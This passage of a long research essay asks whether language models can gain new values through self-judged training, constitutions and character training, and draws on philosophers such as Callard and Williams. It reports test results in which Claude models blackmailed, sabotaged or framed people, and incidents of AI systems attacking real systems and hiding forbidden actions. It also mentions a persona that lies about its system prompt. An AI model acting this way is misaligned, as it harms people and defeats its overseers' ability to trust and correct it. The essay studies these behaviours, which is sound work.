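People supplied the opinions or preferences in both studies, so neither shows what a model would choose. The results do suggest that a DPO-based loop will tend to preserve the values a model starts with, unless the model's judgements consistently favour different ones.

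### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Another way to give a model influence over its values is to let it edit its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, while its weights stay fixed. Stroganov (2026) did this in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* with six models from late 2025 or earlier, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, test it in conversations, adopt it and repeat, or declare that it had finished. In some of the 54 runs the model had no assigned goal, in some it was asked to make itself better, and in others it was asked to make itself happier.

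Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs, and were already in the first prompt the model wrote. No model adopted deception or power-seeking as a value. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's answers. The prompts seem to reflect leanings the models already had.

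This core was only partly stable. A value could count as shared even if it was missing from four of a model's nine runs. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all the words an earlier prompt had contained from one of four groups: honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight.

The most unusual content appeared when the models were told to become happier. GPT-5.1 wrote itself long lists of permissions, such as being allowed to stop without second-guessing itself, and one of its prompts grew to more than 2,800 words. GPT-4o stopped mentioning that it was an AI. Neither happened in the other runs, so that instruction probably prompted these themes. Even if they count as new standards, the models did not develop them on their own.

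The weights never changed, so the same model wrote and judged every version. That alone could explain why familiar values kept reappearing, and it makes the result weak evidence about loops that retrain the judge.

A value in a prompt may also have no effect on what the model does. Stroganov had models answer the same question under an old prompt and its replacement, then asked a blind judge to pick the better answer. One GPT-4o run had gone through 101 versions, often described in the commit note as a major advance. In 20 comparisons of GPT-4o's old and new prompts, the judge never reliably preferred either answer. For GPT-5.1, the judge preferred the old prompt's answer eight times and the new prompt's three times. Stroganov did not test whether the answers were honest when the prompt kept the word "honesty".

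Written values can still affect behaviour. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave Claude Opus 5 short value statements based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, then had it improve a program over 15 sessions. One statement favoured openness to change and the opposing one favoured conservation. On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, every agent with the openness statement switched to a different search method, while every agent with the conservation statement kept the column-based method. The openness agents also scored higher.

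When Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their own statements on this problem, the differences in score shrank about threefold. Openness agents did worse than before and conservation agents did better. Most of the revised statements were several times their original length and highly specific to the task. The agents may have replaced general values with notes on how to draw polygons, which could make their scores converge without giving them any shared values.

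## Experiments that draw out values or supply them in writing

A pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, often answers moral questions erratically. Researchers have tried two ways to make its answers more consistent. One is to search for a set of judgements that are coherent according to the model and train on those. The other is to write down the values they want and have the model apply them. The model produces most of the training data either way, but in the second case people choose the standard.

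### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), the search over sets of answers that the coherence theory describes. They turn each task into claims that are true or false, such as that one response is more helpful and harmless than another. The search looks for labels with a high score

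$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims})-I$$

where x_i is a claim, y_i is its label, P is the pretrained model's probability, I counts contradictions between labels, and α weights the two parts. The sum is high when the model could guess each label from the others, which suggests that they all express one concept.

1. The software gives random labels to eight claims.
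2. It picks a claim and shows it to the model along with the other labelled claims. The label that the model finds more probable becomes the candidate.
3. If the candidate contradicts an existing label, the software tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score. For example, two different answers to the same problem cannot both be correct.
4. If the score rises, the software accepts the change. If it falls by Δ, the software still accepts the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks during the search. With α = 50, a change that lowers the sum of log-probabilities by 0.1 has a 61% chance of acceptance at first and a 2% chance after 1,000 steps.
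5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models in per cent. The supplied labels for the first two tasks are reference answers. For Alpaca, each supplied label is one human annotator's choice, and the majority vote of four people counts as correct.

| Task | Asked directly | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
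| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K (checking solutions) | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca (helpful and harmless) | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The outcome depends little on the labels the search starts with. When Wen and colleagues started it with eight wrong labels on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately. The model also performed better with ICM's labels than with reference labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, so ICM's mistakes seem to follow a pattern that fits the model's existing concepts. On Alpaca, the trained model disagreed with the human majority about a third of the time. Some of these disagreements may reflect the model's own standard, which it would apply more consistently after training on ICM labels.

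Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses with a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train an assistant. One of Anthropic's production reward models scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. People still chose the standard that Sonnet applied, which was whether one response was more "helpful, harmless, and honest" than another.

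### The sun-poem test

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and the researchers always counted that poem as the better one. Llama 70B had to judge which poem was better without being told the rule, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

They conclude that the method can elicit a concept only if it is salient to the model, meaning the model readily connects it with the question. The data-processing inequality would also predict this result. Only the researchers knew about the preference for the sun, so a search through the model's own judgements could find it only by luck.

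The test is less informative about whether coherence can create values, because it scored the labels only against the researchers' rule. If the search had settled on a firm preference for melancholy poems, and melancholy was unrelated to the sun, the score would still have been about 50%. To detect such a preference, someone would have to look for what the chosen poems had in common and then check whether the model had favoured it before the search.

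The rule was also simple enough for the model to apply. It probably would have done so if the prompt had said that poems about the sun are better, though Wen and colleagues did not report trying this.

### Moral judgements without human labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral questions using four pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. On 2,024 everyday judgements from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral opinions, ICM's labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, Llama-3.1-8B did only slightly better than chance, and Llama-3.1-70B scored about 75%. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models.

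The gains on ETHICS, a benchmark organized by moral theory, were uneven. On commonsense morality, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. On utilitarianism, it rose only from 52% to 60% for the smaller Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of weighing consequences for many people. But their sample question only requires judging which of two afternoons spent playing with a younger brother was more pleasant. The two descriptions are so similar that it may be hard to guess why people prefer one.

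They also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements that each pair one of 38 human rights with one of 213 groups of people, such as "women have the right to equal pay". The pretrained models got 11.97% of these wrong on average and chat versions 9.85%, while ICM's labels were wrong for 4.1%. Accuracy improved least on statements about religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

Some of these errors may not be prejudice, since a model that denies that North Koreans have the right to defend themselves in court might be describing North Korea accurately. All the models made far fewer errors when the statements said that people "should have" a right. The improvement is also roughly what a search for coherence should produce, because the pretrained models already gave the expected answer about 88% of the time and the search could extend that pattern to the exceptions.

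Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning that ICM can bring out. The models' scores suggest that their moral standards came from pretraining, since ICM received no human labels and could hardly have matched so many human judgements by chance. It is less clear how much the models' values changed. Wen and colleagues note that a pretrained model without examples lacks the context to understand a task and performs close to chance. A low score before ICM may therefore mean that the model did not understand the task. A fairer baseline would give the model a few examples with random labels, which teach the format without revealing the answers.

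A better moral score is also poor evidence of a new value because the benchmarks reward agreement with existing human opinion. If a model developed a standard that the annotators did not share, any answer where that standard led it to disagree with them would count as a mistake. The gains on rights and commonsense morality look most like the model applying an existing standard more consistently. That can still change the answers users get. Detecting a standard that people lack would require studying the model's errors.

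### When the model answers a different question

The most coherent set of labels may not answer the question the researchers asked. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods related to ICM, but not ICM itself, on data with a competing pattern. The closest method was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples, then labels them again with its earlier labels in the prompt. Other methods trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity.

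In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the correct solution to a mathematics problem after the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

The researchers then used political statements that varied independently in truth and political leaning. With a prompt about which statements were true, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. With a prompt about whether comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting was an exception on the comments, so not every method close to ICM fails this way.

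A judge trained on such labels might reward a political leaning as if it were truth. The leaning would already have been in the model, but training would cause it to determine answers to questions where it previously had not. The developer might not notice, because these methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels to compare with.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with normative political claims, for which they wanted intermediate scores. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A method that gave equally confident scores to both would get about 50%, and one that gave confident scores only to the mathematics would get close to 100%. None of the unsupervised methods reached 60%. Training on confident labels like these could turn a weak or divided political leaning into a firm one. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture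 is artificial, but a set of moral questions would often mix settled and contested cases in the same way.

### What a judge inherits from pretraining

A model's leanings can also affect a judge that learns from human preferences, because developers usually build reward models from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built from either Llama or Gemma. They used 54 prompts. Half were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked about the worst. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to each prompt. The researchers then compared the ranks of words on two lists that psychologists had validated, one for agency (such as "success" and "skills") and one for communion (such as "love" and "friends").

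Reward models built from Llama ranked agency words higher than those built from Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized and reversed when the prompt asked about the worst thing. The same contrast appeared in the probabilities that the original pretrained models gave these words. Christian and colleagues also calculated the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, using the log ratio of their probabilities. Among 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol.

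To see whether preference data could remove the bias, they trained reward models from both families on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the bias required about 100,000 preference pairs or more, but this did not close the gap between Qwen and the other two families. Another group's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and might have preserved its leanings too.

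A self-judging loop has even less to counteract such a bias. Yuan and colleagues' two rounds used fewer than 11,000 preference pairs, all determined by the model's own grades. If a Llama model and a Gemma model went through the same loop, each one's grades would probably reflect its own bias, and training could then reinforce it.

The match between reward scores and pretrained probabilities also weakens the contrast between judgement rewards and confidence rewards. A judge can favour answers that the model seldom writes, but on these broad values the reward models tended to favour words that were already more probable under the pretrained models they were built from. This evidence comes from one-word answers and separately trained reward models, so a model that grades full responses against a detailed prompt may behave differently.

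### How a written text becomes a default

Developers can steer the judge by giving it written principles or traits. In constitutional AI and character training, they include this text in the prompt while the model writes or judges responses. They then train the model on the results without the text in the prompt, so that it comes to behave as if the text were still there.

The rule for the ideal DPO update shows what this should do. Let c be the text. Suppose each preferred response comes from the model with c in its prompt and each rejected one from the same model without it. As in the experiments that always preferred the latest model, the implied reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and the ideal result is

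$$\pi'(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x,c)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, the trained model behaves without the text c exactly as the starting model did with it. If the starting model flatters users in 80% of its answers without c and 20% with it, the trained model flatters them in 20% without c. With β = 0.5, training overshoots, and the share falls below 2%. This is sharpening in the broad sense because the reward comes from the model's own probabilities, although whoever wrote c chose what it says.

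Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes an early use of a written trait list in a commercial model, Claude 3. Claude wrote messages that a user might send on topics relevant to a trait. Given the list, it then wrote several responses to each message in line with the traits and ranked the responses by how well they fitted. Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings to train Claude to have the traits. One trait was a commitment to telling people the truth instead of what they want to hear.

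Claude produced all the data, but Anthropic describes constructing the traits as a "hands-on process" in which researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. The company also speculated that it might one day give Claude broad traits and let it explore and adopt its own considered views. That would leave more room for values that nobody had specified, but the 2024 procedure rewarded responses only for how well they fit the listed traits.

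### Characters built from about ten sentences

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a reproducible version of character training in *Open Character Training*. They wrote 11 constitutions of about ten first-person statements each. The characters included a sarcastic one, a loving one, one devoted to humanity's flourishing and one that hides harm in helpful-sounding advice. The researchers trained each character into three instruction-tuned models with four to eight billion parameters.

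In the first stage of training, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its context, while the model being trained answered without it. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to favor the larger model's answers over its own. In the second stage, the partly trained model wrote 12,000 texts about or in its new character, and the researchers trained it to imitate them. Ten thousand were reflections on itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 were conversations between two copies of the model.

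To test how deep the change went, Maiya and colleagues told the models to stop role-playing and respond as their real selves, then used a separate classifier to identify the character from the response. Models that had only received the character in a system prompt often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants, while the trained models usually stayed in character. In a harder test, the trained model had to continue from an answer written by the original model. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often its identifications are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

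| Model | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The self-written texts therefore made the character more persistent, although nobody selected the ones that expressed it best. This need not conflict with the finding that traits seldom grow stronger through imitation. The classifier measured whether a character was recognisable, and a character can appear more reliably without becoming more extreme.

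Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits the models chose to express. They offered a model two of about 150 traits, told it to adopt one without naming it, and had GLM 4.5 Air guess the choice from the response. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so a shared text can largely override differences between starting models. Some of the agreement may come from GLM 4.5 Air, which wrote the preferred answers for all three models in the first stage and also judged the results.

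The constitution described only desired behaviour, but the models also became less inclined toward the opposite traits. They had evidently filled in part of the character from what they already associated with it. The second stage gave them more opportunity to do this. One Llama model with a nonchalant character restated its constitution as eight guiding principles, but it also invented a new meaning for the name "Llama". Maiya and colleagues suggest that such texts teach details beyond the constitution, but they did not test whether any of those details became standards that guided later choices.

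### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether written principles could change what a model does under pressure. The tests placed Claude in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action 22% of the time. The table shows the rate after further training on different data.

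| Training data | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Refusals in situations like the tests | 15% |
| The same kind of refusals, written with principles in the system prompt | about 3% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas, rewritten to fit the constitution | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

Claude had refused to do harm in all the examples used for the first two rows. The principles mainly led it to discuss ethics and values more actively in its explanations. The researchers removed the principles from the prompt before training, so the model learned from the reasoning that the principles had produced.

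The advice data were much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. They still worked as well as about 28 times as much data built to resemble the tests. Most of the effect depended on having Claude reread its answer alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite it to fit. The prompt for the earlier draft had encouraged answers in line with the constitution in general terms, which achieved little. Claude could apply the standard when it had the specific text in front of it, and training on the rewritten answers made it do so without the text.

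Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. In one test, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the training included no examples of how to act in that situation. In other experiments, the improvement from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. They found that documents worked better than chat examples for teaching the constitution's content, which they call "new knowledge we want to teach". But a model can know what the constitution asks for without being guided by it. After this training, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

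Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in them, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, whose training had relied on the broader methods. A trait that appears only in situations resembling the training data is closer to a habit than to a value. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

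### What the text adds and what the model already had

A standard trained in from a prompt can be new to the model's response distribution even if the model already understood it. For example, a model might seldom give a frank answer when a user wants praise, but do so by default after training. The starting model could already write or recognise frank answers when prompted. Such a value cannot be new in the strongest sense, because the starting model applied it when prompted with the constitution. But it can still reverse the model's usual ranking of answers or extend a familiar standard to new cases.

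Training on documents is harder to classify, because the model does not have to apply the text before learning from it. The constitution contains facts that a pretrained model could not have known, such as how Anthropic wants Claude to weigh one consideration against another. Even if the model already understood honesty and kindness, a particular ordering of them might be new. To test this, researchers could give the same dilemmas to the trained model and to the pretrained model with the constitution in its prompt. If both resolved them the same way, training would only have made that ordering the default.

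The writers of the text largely determine which values the model ends up with. This is clearest in the open experiments, where about ten sentences determined whether the same starting models became loving or malicious. The model determines much of what the sentences mean in practice, including which unmentioned traits they rule out and how they apply to a new dilemma. No experiment has measured the writers' and the model's contributions on a common scale, and they probably cannot be added up, since the text has no effect without a model that can interpret it.

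*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names "several Claude models" among its authors and says that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. A judgement that a model makes while helping to draft such a text can therefore become part of the standard for its successors, even if no self-reward reinforced it. The author list cannot show whether any particular principle began this way, or whether the people involved would have written it anyway.

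## Philosophical arguments about whether existing values can produce new ones

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can gain new values or only work out what their existing ones imply. The same question arises for the model that came to condemn cruelty to lobsters as well as dogs. Most of the arguments concern people, so their implications for language models depend on how closely models resemble people in the relevant ways.

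### A dilemma about changing one's own values

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Strawson (1994) argues that nobody can be ultimately responsible for their own character. To choose for reasons what kind of person to be, someone must already have principles to choose by. To be responsible for those principles, they must have chosen them using earlier principles, and so on without end. Strawson accepts that people change, but holds that heredity and earlier experience determine which changes they attempt and how far they succeed. He also argues that adding chance would not make anyone more responsible. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman replies that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the demand that responsible people create themselves.

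Callard (2018) turns this regress into a dilemma about values in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*. If a new value follows from a person's existing values, the person has only worked out what they were already committed to. If it does not follow, it came from accident or outside influence, and the person did not bring about the change themselves. Suppose someone values E and discovers that M is the only way to get it. If they come to value M as a means, what they ultimately want hasn't changed. If they hated M beforehand but didn't give up E, either they always cared more about E than about avoiding M, or the choice was arbitrary.

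The first half of the dilemma is close to the sharpening account. The second half does not rule out new values in a model, because a standard that arose through accidents of sampling would still be new, though it would be wrong to credit the model with creating it.

Callard also considers whether people can change their values by judging them. A feminist might conclude that she ought to care about a form of activism that doesn't interest her. Reaching that conclusion wouldn't make her care, so she would have to work on herself, as people do when they join a gym hoping to learn to enjoy exercise. Callard calls this self-cultivation and argues that it creates no new values, because the goal comes from values the person already has.

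Training on a judgement reward looks much like self-cultivation, because it brings the model's writing into line with the scores it already gives. This kind of change can still be dramatic. Callard discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager and left Wall Street for clown school. His life changed completely, but he had little to learn about what he valued.

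### Guidance by a value only partly grasped

Callard answers the dilemma by arguing that people can aspire to a value they do not yet fully understand. Someone who is bored by classical music may still have an inkling that something in it is worth loving. They take a class, try to please the teacher and pinch themselves to stay awake at concerts. They cannot derive a love of music from their present values, because they do not yet know what that love is like, but they are not acting at random.

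Callard separates two requirements for creating oneself. Under the continuity requirement, the standards that apply to one of the two selves, earlier or later, must depend on those that apply to the other. Under the novelty requirement, the later self must have a value that does not depend on the earlier self's values. The two conflict only if the earlier self has to be the source of the standards. Callard instead makes the later self the source. For example, the later self who loves music sets the standard for judging the earlier self's efforts to love it. The early desires still cause the later ones, but whether they were good attempts depends on the value the person was trying to acquire.

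Callard argues that such a reversal is possible because people do create themselves and nothing else explains how. A follower of Strawson could deny that people create themselves, since the inkling and the persistence to pursue it may both come from upbringing or luck. Callard's account explains how someone can work toward a value they lack, but not why they are the kind of person who would.

Self-judged training may start from something like an inkling of a value, since a model can favour a certain kind of reply faintly and inconsistently, and later versions may apply the preference more reliably. But someone who aspires to a value considers their present taste inadequate. Because they cannot tell whether they are doing well, they rely on the judgement of people who already have the value, and do so less as they improve. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, later judges do not go back and correct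 earlier judges' scores. CREAM gives the earlier judge some authority over the later one by discounting preferences that the earlier judge did not share.

Character training comes closer, because a constitution describes a character that the model does not yet reliably have. A larger model that answers in that character plays a role like a teacher's. Callard allows parents and teachers to help a great deal, as long as the learner takes part in the work. It is unclear what taking part would mean for a model. Rewriting its answers to fit a constitution might count, but no experiment has tested whether a model treats its current standard as something to outgrow.

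### Deliberation that can change its starting point

Williams (1981), in *Internal and External Reasons*, argues that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their existing motivations. These include emotional reactions, loyalties and ways of evaluating things as well as desires. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army because his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. If no sound deliberation would take him from his own motivations to enlisting, Williams thinks the family is wrong or confused to claim that he has a reason to enlist. A moving speech might make him want to enlist, but that would not show that he had a reason before he heard it.

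Williams thinks deliberation can do more than unfold a person's existing values. On his account, it includes finding ways to satisfy two aims at different times, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what a vague aim amounts to, such as what would make for an entertaining evening. People can also discover that a desire rests on a mistake, as when a man wants to drink a liquid he thinks is gin but is actually petrol. Vividly imagining an outcome can end a desire for it, and imagination can also create new desires. Williams sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion.

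If that is right, there is often no definite answer to whether someone's present values already contain a new one. A person can start deliberating from their existing motivations alone and still arrive at something that nobody, including them, could have predicted.

In self-judged training, any deliberation has to happen in the text the model writes, for example when it justifies a score or compares two replies. A reward based on the model's confidence allows little of this, but a judging prompt could ask the model to imagine how a reply would affect the user a month later. If this changed the verdict, training could teach the model to regularly write the kind of reply the new verdict favors. The process would count as deliberation only if the written reasoning influenced the score, which a developer would have to test.

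### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls proposed for moral philosophy and Norman Daniels developed, also starts from what people already think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people begin with the judgements they make when well informed, calm and without a personal stake. They then look for principles that would explain those judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise one or the other until the whole set agrees.

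Narrow reflective equilibrium only smooths out irregularities in a person's existing judgements. The wide version, which Rawls and Daniels prefer, also considers rival principles, arguments against them and theories from other fields. Even firm convictions are only "provisional fixed points", so a person can end up rejecting a judgement they were sure of. The philosopher Michael DePaul allows for conversion, as when someone comes to accept the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche. Daniels points out in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the process can add beliefs as well as modify them. But a new principle changes a person's views only if they find it convincing, so even a conversion depends on their own judgement at each step.

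The search for coherent labels resembles the narrow version. It can reverse a judgement to make it consistent with the others, but it does not involve proposing principles or weighing arguments.

Rawls also allows people to discard judgements in which they have little confidence. Critics object that someone with far-right views might feel a faint attraction to equality, and discarding it would remove the one judgement that could lead them to change their views. Training methods that reward confidence or filter out unstable verdicts may likewise remove the beginnings of a new standard along with the noise.

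To avoid circularity, Daniels adds that the background theory supporting a principle should not rest on the same judgements that the principle fits. This is hard to ensure when one model writes the replies, scores them and supplies the principles that explain the scores.

*Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (Millgram, 2014) discusses an argument by the philosophers Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji that checking one's views for coherence only makes existing views explicit and consistent. They think deep change requires a critic whom one trusts enough to hear the criticism as one's own. Millgram thinks they underrate criticism from within. Nietzsche observed that someone trained in intellectual honesty may eventually question its value. In Millgram's experience, most positions turn out to be untenable when the people who hold them examine them closely.

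Yet Millgram also doubts that reflective equilibrium works for most philosophical problems, and suggests using it as a warning that once a person's views all agree, it is time to try out some alien ones. Yuan and colleagues' loop instead drops any prompt on which all the model's scores are the same.

### Selecting a character the model already knows

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an account of training that leaves much less room for new values. Pretraining teaches a language model to simulate a vast range of real and fictional characters. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. Each training example serves as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. In the strictest version of this view, if h is a possible character and training reinforces reply y to prompt x, then

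$$P(h\mid x,y)\propto P(h)\,P(y\mid x,h)$$

Suppose a model initially assigns 95% probability to an honest assistant character and 5% to one that lies when convenient. Training then reinforces a false claim to have no system prompt, which the honest character would make 2% of the time and the dishonest one 60%. The dishonest character's probability rises to 61%. Marks and colleagues make the same prediction without numbers, so they recommend training the assistant to say that it cannot share its instructions. A character that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however many examples follow. If training only reweighted its existing characters, a self-judging model could never acquire a standard that none of them had.

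The account explains some otherwise puzzling results. Models trained to write insecure code that users had not asked for later expressed a wish to harm people, apparently because both behaviours suggest a malicious character. This did not happen when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled the change was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

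Marks and colleagues think the strict version, in which post-training adds nothing new, goes too far. Some internal features appear only after post-training, although in one study these made up less than 1% of all features. In another study, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn new abilities rather than reveal old ones. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training could make the persona account less complete, though they had not noticed it becoming a worse guide during 2025.

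They also describe a way to add new characters. Claude's constitution is partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character, with traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable without lasting memory. People write the description of this character and put it into the training data, whereas self-judgement by itself provides no comparable source of new characters.

### Whether people do anything more

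Someone who thinks existing values can produce new ones can accept most of the persona account and reply that human values may change in the same way. Much of what Williams calls deliberation consists of combining, weighing or specifying motivations a person already has. A person who slowly comes to put honesty before loyalty has only changed the weight of two old values, but friends might reasonably say that the person's values have changed.

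Learning a value by imitation does not settle whether it is new to the learner. Callard says that people who want to love music begin by acting like those who already do. A well-read adult who adopts a creed at fifty may have understood it for decades and been able to argue for it. If familiarity with a standard kept it from being new, well-read people would acquire few new values. A large language model's training data includes nearly every written standard, so that test would make new values almost impossible for it by definition.

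But people also meet others who disagree with them and face the consequences of their actions. Someone who tells a comforting lie may lose a friend when the truth comes out. Callard gives teachers and mentors a large role in how people acquire values, and Williams allows for persuasion. In a closed self-judging loop, the user is represented only by a prompt, so the model gets no feedback from the user on its answers.

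The model can imagine the complaint because its pretraining text contains many stories of lies that went wrong. Imagining it may change the model's verdict in the way Williams describes, but the model relies on expectations it already has, and nothing in the training loop corrects them if they are mistaken. Training on real conversations and their outcomes could correct them, but the model would then no longer be learning only from its own judgement.

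### Candour, kindness and a grieving user

In an invented case that illustrates these distinctions, a user's mother has died of a stroke. The user waited an hour before calling an ambulance and asks whether calling sooner would have saved her. The honest answer is that it might have. The model scores each reply for candour and kindness, and the reward is the sum of the two scores. The last column gives the ideal result of training with β = 1.

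| Reply | Starting probability | Candour | Kindness | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing would have helped | 60% | 1 | 5 | 21% |
| It might have helped, but many people would have waited too | 30% | 4 | 4 | 76% |
| It might have helped | 10% | 5 | 1 | 3% |

The two standards rank the second reply first only when they are combined. The model's usual reply changes from a comforting falsehood to a gentle truth. This counts only as a reversed ranking, the weakest of the three degrees of new value, because the starting model's scores already favoured the gentle truth.

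Intensification would leave the order unchanged. A log-probability reward would intensify an existing tendency by making the comforting falsehood even more common. A judgement reward could do so too, for instance if the judge scored expressions of sympathy highly and the model came to fill its replies with them. Callard describes a person trying to become kind who, after hurting someone, worries so much about their own progress that they attend less to the other's pain. A model that keeps telling a grieving user how much it cares has a similar fault.

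Before training, a model might firmly favour telling patients the truth gently, while its judgements about bereaved people change with the wording of the question. If the trained model favoured gentle truthfulness in both cases and gave the same reason, training would have extended an existing standard to people it had not reliably covered.

A settled priority between candour and kindness is harder to classify. In the table, the blunt reply and the comforting falsehood both total six. If chance differences in early scores favoured candour and later judges reinforced the result, the model might end up putting candour first whenever the two conflict. Callard discusses a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man is torn between looking after his mother and fighting for his country. In Callard's view, choosing his mother creates no new value, since he already cared about both.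 The model's priority would give it a stable answer it lacked before, which is more than intensification. But the starting model would probably have put candour first if asked to judge as a blunt doctor, and kindness first if asked to judge as a consoling friend, so neither priority is new in the strongest sense.

Suppose instead that the trained model comes to prefer replies that first ask whether the user wants an answer now. This preference could come from candour and kindness, even though it looks like a new standard because neither explicitly requires asking permission. The model could be satisfying the two at different times, as Williams describes, with comfort first and the facts when the user is ready. The starting model might also have preferred such replies if asked to judge as a hospice nurse. If the persona account is even roughly right, researchers looking for earlier signs of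 a standard should ask the model to judge as a wide range of characters, as well as varying the judging prompts.

A stronger candidate for a new standard would be a preference for replies that leave the question of blame unanswered, even over replies that are equally candid, kind and close to what the user asked for. If the trained model applied this preference consistently and a broad search of the starting model found no trace of it, that would be good evidence of a new standard. The preference might still have begun as an accident of sampling, and Callard would then not regard it as the model's own work. It might also be bad for grieving users, some of whom need to hear that they were not to blame.
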